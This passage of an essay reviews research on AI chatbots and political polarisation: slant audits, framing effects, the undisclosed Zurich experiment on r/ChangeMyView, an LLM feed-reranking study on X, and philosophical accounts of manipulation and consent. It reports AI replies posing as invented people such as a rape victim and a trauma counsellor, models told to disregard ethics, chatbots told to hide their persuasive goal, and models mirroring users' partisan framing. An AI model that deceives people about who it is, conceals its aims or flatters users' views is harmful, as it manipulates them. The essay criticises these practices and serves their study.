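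A deeper objection is that the two subjects in a pair may deserve different treatment. One pair is drug decriminalisation and the war on drugs, and one template asks for evidence that the subject is good. If the research favours one of these policies, an honest model will have more to say for it. Other pairs are barely comparable. Systemic racism is a claim about how society works, while its partner, rugged individualism, is an ideal. Phan and colleagues list false balance, which means giving unequal arguments equal weight, as a manipulative technique, and a model that learned symmetry too well could produce it. They reply that the training affects only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone. But people also dispute where consensus ends, and the researchers cite a finding that training models to be truthful made them lean further left.

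The method can detect unequal treatment but can't show whether it is justified. For religion, a developer might argue that sweeping attacks on a minority faith do more harm than attacks on a majority one. People could debate that policy more easily if the developer stated it than if it appeared only as a difference in tone. Some tests could avoid this difficulty by keeping the merits constant. A researcher might ask a model to summarise the same budget speech twice, attributing it once to a Democratic governor and once to a Republican one. Any consistent difference between the summaries would have to come from the party label.

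It is also unclear whether people write such prompts. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the blog AI as Normal Technology criticised an earlier study for constraining the model with artificial prompts far from real use. One of Phan and colleagues' templates produces prompts like "Tell me how bad capitalism is. Don't hold back!", which isn't a typical question either.

### The same question from different people

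*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports preliminary results from tests of ChatGPT in the accounts of 160 US users. The users were in five states with competitive Senate races, and the tests ran in the last four days before the midterm elections. A browser extension asked ChatGPT about the candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off.

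The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time. Comparing two answers without memory shows how much slant varies by chance, and any extra difference between an answer with memory and one without can be attributed to personalisation. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) and were not told whether memory had been on. Political bias in the judges matters less here than in the matched-request test, because a judge that rates every answer half a point too far to the left does so with memory on and off, and the error cancels out when the ratings are compared.

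Switching memory on increased the difference in slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. If the effect is equally large on both sides, memory moves the answers Democrats and Republicans receive about 0.2 standard deviations apart, which is still small. The judges found an outright recommendation on how to vote in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources and attributes the slant to what the answers emphasised.

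The audit measured answers, not their effect on readers. It may also understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

The wording of a question can make a larger difference. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the US, the UK and Australia. They asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for example "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The models' stated positions moved toward the side whose words the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Changing the words reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of cases for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

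Building a claim into the question moved the models further, by 1.14 points, but part of that figure may not be a change of position. A model could consistently agree both that immigration helps the economy and that it puts pressure on public services. The scoring counts the first agreement as pro-immigration and the second as anti-immigration, so the model would appear to have changed position. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

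They also gave the models short biographies of the user. The models' answers moved left for a user described as liberal and right for one described as conservative, and stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. These were survey-style tests with explicit cues, which probably explains why the effects look larger than those of ChatGPT's memory. For a depolarising chatbot, this means two opponents could receive different accounts of immigration under the same system prompt because each asked in their own side's language.

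This kind of mirroring could reinforce divisions, but Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test its effects on users, and there is some evidence against the idea. The Living Library quotes a Financial Times analysis which found that, on average, chatbots direct committed partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when they have information about the user's politics. The two findings are compatible. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), a chatbot might give a user at 10 an answer at 40, and a user at 90 an answer at 50. Each user would get an answer closer to their own side than the other user's answer, but more moderate than their existing view.

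## Two field experiments, one with consent and one without

Almost everyone in the experiments described so far knew they were in a study, and researchers paid most of them to take part. People may respond differently when they are online for their own reasons. Two field experiments came closer to those conditions by testing AI on platforms people already used. One showed AI-written arguments to Reddit users who did not know they were being studied. The other used a language model to reorder what volunteers saw on the social network X.

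### Undisclosed AI on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a forum with almost four million members on the discussion site Reddit. Someone posts an opinion, other people argue against it, and the author awards a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

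Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- *Generic*: the models that wrote the reply saw only the post.
- *Personalised*: another model first read up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which the writing models could then use.
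- *Community style*: a version of GPT-4o, trained on replies that had earned deltas, wrote the reply.

The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The winning reply went up after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

Many replies were written as if by people who did not exist. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the announcement that made the experiment public, lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who described poor care in a foreign hospital. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label these comments. In 43% of them, the writer claimed a personal identity, such as a race, a profession or a history of trauma. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the labels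 and found no systematic errors. They also report that at least some of the models that wrote the comments had instructions to disregard the ethical implications.

### The claimed success rate

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

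The draft concludes that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But the researchers randomised only between the three kinds of AI reply, so the comparison with humans is not experimental. The human figure covers ordinary replies, many of which presumably took little effort. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and found that the personalised AI did better than about 99% of them.

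The treatment of deleted posts is a bigger problem. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but discarded every post that later disappeared, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the published rates imply roughly 70 deltas. That is 15% of the remaining posts but only 7% of all the posts they replied to, assuming the deleted ones produced none. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives final totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. (It is unclear why this comment count is higher than the archive's.) A rate of 8% would still be almost three times the human one. However, the draft does not say whether the human figure also leaves out deleted posts. If people who delete their posts are harder to persuade, leaving their posts out of only the AI figure would exaggerate the AI's advantage.

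A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. In the draft's example, a poster awards one to a reply that raised factors they had ignored, which they could do without giving up their original opinion. Nobody checked later whether any change of opinion had lasted.

The difference between personalised and generic replies was well within what chance could produce, so profiling people had no detectable benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found weak effects of personalisation among consenting participants.

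The draft reports that no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments, and suggests that networks of bots could blend into online communities. However, a Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. The moderators could list only 13 that were still active.

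### Advice, complaint and retreat

The experiment grew out of a project on depolarisation. The university told Research Live that its ethics committee for the arts and social sciences received an application in April 2024 for four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". The committee called one of the studies, which would use chatbots in online forums, "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not comply fully with the rules.

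According to the moderators, the researchers also replaced the values-based arguments in their application with personalised ones without first consulting the committee. The researchers had cited a provision that lets several studies share one application before anyone has settled the details of each. Such a provision makes it hard for a committee to judge what participants will experience.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise, advise against publication and require moderators' permission before similar studies. The chair of the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the committee had no power to prevent publication. The university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because it considered the risks minimal and the insights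 important. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing legal demands against the university and the researchers (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers had at first defended the study, but then apologised. They said they would not publish the results and had permanently stopped using the data. The committee promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before experiments on them.

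Responsibility for the experiment is still disputed. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, so the researchers alone are responsible. However, the draft cites approval from the university's ethics committee, the same committee that issued the warning. At the time of Swissinfo's report, the university was investigating internally, and Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation. Neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced an outcome since.

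### The researchers' defence

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. People may indeed respond differently when they know a machine is arguing with them, but that justifies concealing only that the writer was an AI. The AI could have argued about policing without claiming to be Black, or about sexual consent without claiming to be a survivor.

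Asking the moderators in private would not have alerted the users. The moderators say they would have refused, which would have ended the study on that forum. But a duty to ask permission means little if researchers can skip it whenever they expect a refusal. The researchers could instead have recruited volunteers for a debating forum and warned them that some members might be AI systems, without saying which. That would have been less realistic, but still closer to ordinary debate than a one-off survey.

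The researchers also argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that the experiment showed nothing new, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving anyone who hadn't consented. That reply goes too far, because an offline test can't show how people react in a live argument, and almost all the other evidence came from people who knew they were in a study. But the question's importance could justify the experiment only if the experiment could answer it, and it had no randomised comparison with human replies. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of another Swiss canton, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics" and that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious".

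The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They still let through the invented rape victim and a comment that accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. According to a magazine report in the AI Incident Database, they later argued that no comment had advocated a harmful position. That doesn't answer the complaint about deception, because someone who confides in a supposed trauma counsellor can be hurt on learning the truth, even if all the advice was sensible. A reviewer who sees only the text also can't know what the reader has been through.

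The researchers described the setting as ethical because the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views. But those users had asked to hear from other people, and the forum's rules guaranteed that they would.

Nobody measured how much harm the experiment did. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, considers the angry response to the announcement evidence of harm. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University is more concerned about the forum itself, and asks whether it can still serve its purpose if members suspect they are arguing with bots. The loss of trust would also affect members who never saw any of the experiment's comments, and reviewing individual comments would not detect it.

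### When researchers may go ahead without consent

Ethics committees do sometimes let researchers study people without asking them first. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva who sits on Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, explains what she would check before agreeing:

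1. The study exposes people only to the sort of risk they face in daily life.
2. No other scientific method can answer the question.
3. The likely gain in knowledge is worth giving up consent.
4. As soon as possible afterwards, the researchers tell participants what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. This is the debriefing.

Research within a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for it. Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administrators, whom researchers would ask for permission before studying its pupils. US federal rules on research with human participants set similar conditions for waiving consent, including that the risk is minimal and that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

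On these criteria, an undisclosed reply about rent control might count as low risk, since people argue with strangers about rents every day. A reply from an invented abuse survivor is different, and Hurst thinks the study would probably have been disqualified because the AI posed as a trauma therapist. She adds that she might not have foreseen this if she had reviewed the application. When a system writes its own messages, a committee has to approve the study before anyone has seen them, so it would need to know what the system is forbidden to do as well as what it is for.

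The debriefing was also poor. The researchers contacted the moderators, who waited 40 days for the university to deal with their complaint before telling users. By then the researchers had analysed the users' responses in their draft.

These conditions apply to experiments that do something to people. Researchers who only collect public posts face looser expectations in practice. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or a similar term. The r/ChangeMyView moderators make a similar distinction. They told Retraction Watch that they gladly give researchers data but would not accept anyone "actively manipulating" members.

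Researchers can tell people they are in a study and get their consent, but withhold or disguise its exact purpose until the end. Psychologists commonly do this when knowing the purpose would change how people behave. The experiment on X took roughly this approach.

### Reordering the feeds of volunteers

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing fewer hostile political posts makes people warmer toward the out-party. Their article, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science*, and a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail. A language model scored other people's posts, and a program used the scores to decide where each post should appear. The model did not talk to anyone or write any political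 content.

The 1,256 people who completed the study were US adults who used X and identified as Democrats or Republicans. They installed a browser extension that intercepted X's recommended feed before it reached the screen. A small classifier picked out the political posts, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 checked each one for eight features taken from the megastudy's measures, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The system treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight features.

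For three days the extension changed nothing, which gave the researchers a baseline. During the next seven, it treated volunteers in one of two ways:

- One group saw hostile posts lower down. The drop was the post's position multiplied by its score and by ten, so a post in third place with a score of 5 would fall by 150 places. A determined reader could still scroll down to it.
- Another group received extra hostile posts at random positions. These came from the feeds of other volunteers who supported the same party.

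Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds. Recruitment ran from 7 July to 14 August 2024, so the experiment took place during the presidential campaign but well before its final weeks.

The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group did. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. Reducing exposure also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

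Piccardi and colleagues describe the gain in warmth as equivalent to undoing about three years of growing polarisation. That sounds more impressive than two degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because polarisation has grown slowly. The gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties widened by 27 degrees in 40 years, or about 0.7 a year. The average treatment in the megastudy reduced animosity by 5 points, more than twice as much, although Voelkel and colleagues used a different measure and took it straight after the treatment. An advantage of reordering a feed is that users don't have to watch a video or talk to a chatbot. It is not known whether the effect would last, or whether it would grow if the reordering continued for months.

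One treatment removed about 91% of the hostile posts that people would have seen and the other added only 23%, yet their estimated effects were similar. The added posts came from the 100 highest-scoring ones available, so they may have been unusually provocative. The intervals are also wide enough that the two effects may have differed.

The volunteers gave informed consent before they installed the extension. They knew they were in a study and that the extension would work on their feed, but Piccardi and colleagues told them only the essentials of its purpose. Afterwards 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. This makes a demand effect less likely. Participants did repeatedly see survey questions in the feed about their feelings towards the other party, but the control groups saw them too.

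### Comparing the two experiments

| | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | None from users or moderators | From every volunteer, in advance |
| Deception | AI posed as people with invented lives | Volunteers knew of the study but not its full purpose |
| Leaving | Impossible for people who did not know about it | Possible at any time |
| Debriefing | A public announcement by the moderators | None mentioned in the ethics section |
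| Comparison group | Human replies, not randomly assigned | Randomly assigned control groups |
| Results | Withdrawn draft | Published article |

Piccardi and colleagues also published their data and code for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, so other researchers can check the result. The Reddit archive contains only the comments, not the model or condition that produced each one, so nobody can use it to repeat the comparison between personalised and generic replies.

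The experiment on X had consent and was the better study, but some of its strengths did not depend on consent. For example, a covert experiment could also have had a proper control group. Consent was also easier to obtain on X without compromising the experiment, because people can agree to have their feed reordered without learning which posts will move. The Reddit researchers would have found it harder to get people's consent to a conversation with an AI system while keeping them convinced that they were talking to a person.

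Both experiments affected people who had not agreed to take part. On Reddit, anyone who read the threads could come across the invented identities. On X, the system scored other people's posts and sometimes hid them from a few hundred readers. This affected each writer very little, but it would matter much more if X adopted the system for everyone, because a language model's scores would then determine which political opinions became hard to find. The model classed 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats'. The difference may reflect what X was recommending, a slant in the model, or both.

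Changing a feed can do harm even when the system writes nothing. Facebook altered users' feeds without asking them to see how this affected their mood, and when the experiment became public in 2014 it drew much of the criticism that the Zurich researchers later faced. The Stanford-led team did ask, but it deliberately showed some volunteers more hostile political posts for a week, which left them colder toward their opponents and angrier while scrolling. The researchers argue that this added no risk, because the posts were already on X and platforms rearrange feeds all the time. That defence is weak for the group that saw more hostility, since they might never have seen those posts otherwise. The volunteers' consent is a better justification, provided the form warned them that their feed might become more unpleasant.

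## When a depolarising conversation is manipulation

In the Reddit experiment, researchers deceived people about who was writing to them, and most people would call that manipulation. Most depolarising chatbots are harder to judge, because users know they are talking to an AI system and much of what it tells them is true. Whether such a chatbot manipulates its users depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

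### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers people reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews many attempts to define manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people don't notice and would find hard to notice. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a counterexample. Many people would call the nagging manipulative, even though the parent can see what the teenager wants and how the nagging works.

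Another account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or impairs a person's ability to reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, treats this as the dominant view and argues against it. In one of his examples, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes the Bible to win religious voters. This works only because the voters reason that he is like them and so deserves their vote. A defender of the dominant view could answer that the politician still impaired their reasoning by giving it a false premise, so Gorin adds a case without one. Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the strongest available arguments for atheism in the hope that he will kill himself. After careful reflection, Jacques does. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons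 or sound arguments. If he is right, a designer can't rule out manipulation just by fact-checking a chatbot's arguments.

In 1996 Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this account but calls it the most influential one. Emotional blackmail is a counterexample. If a friend threatens to end the friendship over someone's vote and means it, the voter believes nothing false and has good reason to be upset. In 2025 Noggle broadened the account so that such pressure also induces a mistake, because it gets people to act against their own better judgement.

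### Applying the accounts to four designs

The table shows how each account would judge four of the designs described earlier.

| Design | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that conceals its target position | Yes | Usually not | If its choice of facts misleads |
| Simulated opponent assigned to agree | Partly | No | Yes, if a bad reason is enough |
| Rewording assistant, as it affects the partner | Yes, if nobody tells the partner | Mostly not | If the courtesy is insincere |
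| Summary with an unintended slant | Yes, if no intent is needed | Debatable | Not on the 1996 version |

Suppose a chatbot is instructed to move users toward supporting a particular level of aid to Ukraine and not to disclose this aim. Its influence is hidden, because users can see its arguments but not why it chose them. The bypassing account would usually not count this as manipulation, since users can still weigh each argument. But the chatbot does trick them if they come to believe, falsely, that they have heard a fair sample of the evidence when they have heard only one side.

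Walter's chatbot is a milder case because it was supposed to argue openly for the moderate position. But its system prompt also told it to make clear that it was not asking for users' opinions, and to end the conversation only once they were convinced. A person who did this would be nagging. The six-minute limit kept the pressure low in the experiment, but a product might have no such limit. None of the three accounts deals easily with pressure that people can see.

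The accounts of manipulation differ more clearly over the simulated opponents in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Users who hear a Republican chatbot agree with them may reasonably infer that some Republicans do. Their reasoning is sound, like that of the voters in Gorin's example, but they can't tell that chance decided what the chatbot would say. If a user had exaggerated the distance between the parties, the trickery account supports two answers. The user's new belief may be closer to the truth, in which case the chatbot hasn't instilled a faulty belief. But the user changed their mind because of a bad reason presented as a good one, which some philosophers in this tradition, such as Claudia Mills, consider the essence of manipulation.

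The rewording assistant that Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested hardly seems to manipulate its user, who reads the suggestions and picks one. If nobody mentions the assistant, its influence on the user's conversation partner is hidden, but courteous wording doesn't prevent the partner from thinking. Dressing up for an interview also influences people without giving them much of a reason, and few would call it manipulation. On the trickery account, whether the partner is manipulated depends on whether the user meant the courtesy, because insincere courtesy gives the partner a false belief.

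The slanted summary raises the question of whether manipulation requires intent. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, nobody had told GPT-4o to take a side in its default history summaries, so on Noggle's 1996 account there was no attempt to trick anyone. Michael Klenk instead treats manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator disregards whether a method reveals reasons to the person it affects. On that view, good intentions don't excuse a developer who never checks for slant.

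Emphasis can be manipulative even though every summary has to emphasise something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse one who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The example concerns deliberate acts, so it doesn't show that a slant nobody knew about is manipulative. It applies better to a developer who has measured a slant, likes its direction and leaves it in place.

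Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethicists often don't need an agreed definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. This approach works well for depolarising conversations because designers can change the features one at a time. They can state the target position, let simulated opponents agree only as often as real ones do, and tell conversation partners about the rewording assistant.

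### The argument for intervening

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. Many would accept it to make a captured terrorist reveal where a bomb is. A defender of depolarising chatbots could therefore admit to some manipulation and argue that the benefits outweigh it. A more ambitious defence would show that there is nothing to excuse:

1. Political polarisation is harmful.
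2. Moving people's opinions toward the middle reduces the harm.
3. Users would endorse that aim.
4. The chatbot's methods respect users' judgement.

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, reject the first premise as a general claim. They argue that polarisation may be a necessary result of efforts to achieve democracy. When a group with less power demands equality, people who would lose status resist, and the two sides move apart. Their main example is Black Lives Matter, a movement against racism and police violence that began in 2013. It campaigned for police reform and provoked an intense backlash among white Americans. They make the same point about the civil rights movement, which helped to turn the US into a multiracial democracy. A researcher who tracked only division in the country would have recorded that movement as a setback.

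Kreiss and McGregor defend some kinds of polarisation, but consider it a problem when groups stop accepting each other as legitimate or stop trusting the other side to hold free and fair elections. A chatbot that makes people like their opponents more won't necessarily help with this, since several treatments in the megastudy reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices.

Hruschka and Appel accept much of the objection. They restrict their aim to disagreements in which both positions are compatible with democracy, and see no value in depolarising a debate when one side's position is racist, sexist or homophobic. They warn that a chatbot that did so might persuade people that the views of those who repress a minority have merit. This restriction is easy to apply in clear cases, but someone has to decide whether it excludes less clear ones, such as voter ID laws. Some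 Americans regard these laws as a way of keeping minorities from voting, and others as a routine safeguard. Anyone who decides that voter ID is a suitable topic for depolarisation has already rejected the first group's description of it.

Another response is to change the goal. *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021) introduces the work of Jonathan Stray, who wants platforms to make conflict more constructive instead of suppressing it. The rewording assistant comes close to this, since it increased respect between opponents without changing their views on guns. Kreiss and McGregor might still object if the courtesy made it easier to ignore what the weaker side was asking for.

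The second premise depends on where the middle is, which is decided by whoever wrote the scale. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, the midpoint was keeping aid at its current level. If the government had halved aid the month before, the same answer would have meant half as much money, and a chatbot aiming for the midpoint would have argued for that lower amount.

The midpoint also depends on where the scale ends. On a scale from 1 (keep aid at its current level) to 7 (send American troops), with a large increase in aid at 4, someone who wants slightly more aid is below the midpoint. On Walter's scale, the same person is above it. A chatbot arguing for the midpoint would therefore argue for more aid on this scale and less on Walter's, and could truthfully call its position the midpoint in both cases. The problem is worse on questions of equal rights. If one side wants a minority to have the vote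 and the other doesn't, the midpoint is a partial right to vote, which few people would call neutral.

A single scale can also hide what people think. Someone who wants more humanitarian aid and fewer weapons might choose the midpoint as a rough average and would look like a moderate who is content with current policy. Walter acknowledges that political scientists have criticised one-dimensional scales as unjustified simplifications.

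Walter's defence is that unhealthy levels of polarisation make democratic compromise difficult, so a tool that reduces them contributes to a public good. On this argument, the midpoint only has to bring people close enough to strike a bargain, whether or not it is correct. That would justify a chatbot that asked users what they could accept. It is a weaker justification for telling them that the moderate position is best, because people can compromise without changing their minds about what is best, as parties in coalition governments often do.

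The third premise is more plausible for some users than for others. Walter mentions Braver Angels, a US citizens' movement that lets its members rehearse difficult political conversations with AI personas and coaches them as they do. People who sign up for that have endorsed the aim for themselves. Walter also suggests that public bodies such as the Library of Congress could offer depolarising chatbots, but their users might only want information. Many people would like politics to be less hostile but have no wish to care less about abortion, so their support for reducing affective polarisation does not extend to reducing issue polarisation.

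Asking users afterwards also doesn't settle whether a chatbot manipulated them. Someone persuaded by a chatbot that moderation is best will probably approve of having become more moderate, but people persuaded by a partisan chatbot could approve of their new views in the same way.

The fourth premise is in doubt whenever a chatbot's success depends on users not knowing something they would consider relevant. A designer can test for this by telling users the missing information and measuring how much of the effect remains.

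### What a user can consent to

Consent to a depolarising conversation can cover at least four things: talking to an AI system, letting it try to persuade, the position it argues for, and its use of personal data. Agreeing to one does not imply agreeing to the others. The Reddit users had invited persuasion, but not from an AI system. Hruschka and Appel's participants knew they were talking to an AI system, but learned only at the end which version they had talked to.

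Researchers can explain details such as the target position in a debriefing minutes later, but commercial chatbots usually have no debriefing, so users keep their new opinion without hearing that explanation. A company therefore has less excuse than a researcher for not telling people the target position beforehand.

People can disagree about how much detail consent requires. Users learn almost nothing from "This assistant may discuss politics", but they would know enough to refuse if they were told "This assistant will try to persuade you that aid to Ukraine should stay at its current level". Walter's participants could work out the target only after the conversation had begun. Some people might happily agree with less detail, as they do when they join a debate without knowing which side their opponent will take. But they would be agreeing only to hear a case against their view, not to every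 method of making it.

Personal data needs separate consent because people often disclose it for another purpose. A user who mentions an immigrant grandmother to explain a view on asylum would expect the chatbot to take her into account in its reply, but might not expect it to use that detail to select the argument most likely to move them. Walter's chatbot received only the user's initial opinion, whereas the Reddit researchers profiled people from their old posts. Given the weak results for tailoring, designers lose very little by avoiding it.

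Some of the people affected never use the chatbot, including the partner who reads reworded messages, the party members whom a simulated opponent represents, and the asylum seekers whose prospects depend on what voters think of them. Requiring consent from all of them would be unreasonable, since ordinary campaigning also affects people who never agreed to it. But they have different interests. The partner is part of the conversation and can easily be told about the assistant. Party members can't each approve how they are portrayed, but they can reasonably demand accuracy. Asylum seekers have an interest in voters hearing true claims about them, whichever side the chatbot argues for.

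Someone who agrees to a ten-minute conversation has not obviously agreed to a year of them. Hruschka and Appel say it is unknown whether repeated exposure would strengthen or weaken the effects they found, so an operator couldn't tell users what they were agreeing to. The operator may also replace the target position without visibly changing the chatbot. Consent to long-term use would mean more if the operator asked for it again at intervals and whenever it changed the target. Users can withdraw at any time, but withdrawing doesn't restore the opinions they had before.

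### Whether disclosure weakens persuasion

The simplest disclosure is a label stating that AI wrote a message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such a label on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

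The labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label therefore removed at most a little under a fifth of the effect. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they hadn't simply ignored it. The result may not apply to every label or topic. The word "expert" could have offset some distrust of AI, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views.

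Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked with an OpenAI model that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the information on the screen around it varied:

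- One group saw no disclosure, and support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100.
- Another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and support rose by 13.1 points.
- A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including its target position and the order to conceal its goal. Support rose by 6.3 points.

The fuller disclosure halved the effect. People who saw it argued back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought the campaign behind the chatbot deserved stronger penalties, although they were hardly any angrier than the others. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they didn't simply give up on the conversation. But everyone had to complete at least two exchanges, so the experiment can't show how many would have left early.

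It is unclear which part of the disclosure mattered. The researchers introduced the chatbot to all three groups as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no disclosure had a strong hint that it would take a side. The group that saw the instructions also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, which may have put them off more than the goal itself. If so, an operator with nothing to conceal would lose less by being open, but nobody has tested this kind of full disclosure with a depolarising chatbot.

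The result is also relevant to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The philosopher Alan Strudler considers an influence manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know how it works. By that standard, about half of the shift among people who saw no disclosure may have been manipulation, because that half disappeared when others were told what the chatbot was doing. The remaining 6.3 points persisted even when people knew, and look more like ordinary persuasion. This division is rough, since some people may have overreacted to the disclosure and dismissed arguments they would otherwise have found convincing.

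When telling people that a machine wrote an argument doesn't change its effect on them, there are two possible interpretations. The reassuring one is that people knew the source, judged the argument on its merits and found it good. An argument about drug prices is no worse because a machine wrote it. The worrying one is that the influence works whether or not people know about it, so disclosure doesn't protect them. The failed warnings in the autocomplete experiments point toward the worrying interpretation.

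Sometimes a label makes no difference simply because people already know they are talking to an AI system. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of each group knew this, including the group that saw no label. That can't explain what Gallegos and colleagues found, because only 31% of the people who saw no author thought that AI had written the message. Their label did inform people, but it still made no detectable difference. This gives some support to the reassuring interpretation for short messages based on evidence.

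A smaller effect after disclosure is just as ambiguous, because people may be examining the arguments more carefully or discounting everything from a source they now dislike. Researchers could distinguish these by also randomly varying the quality of the arguments. If disclosure helps people judge arguments, it should reduce the effect of false or irrelevant ones much more than that of sound ones, whereas an equal reduction would mean that people had only become more suspicious. Neither experiment randomly varied argument quality.

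## Laws, company rules and outside checks

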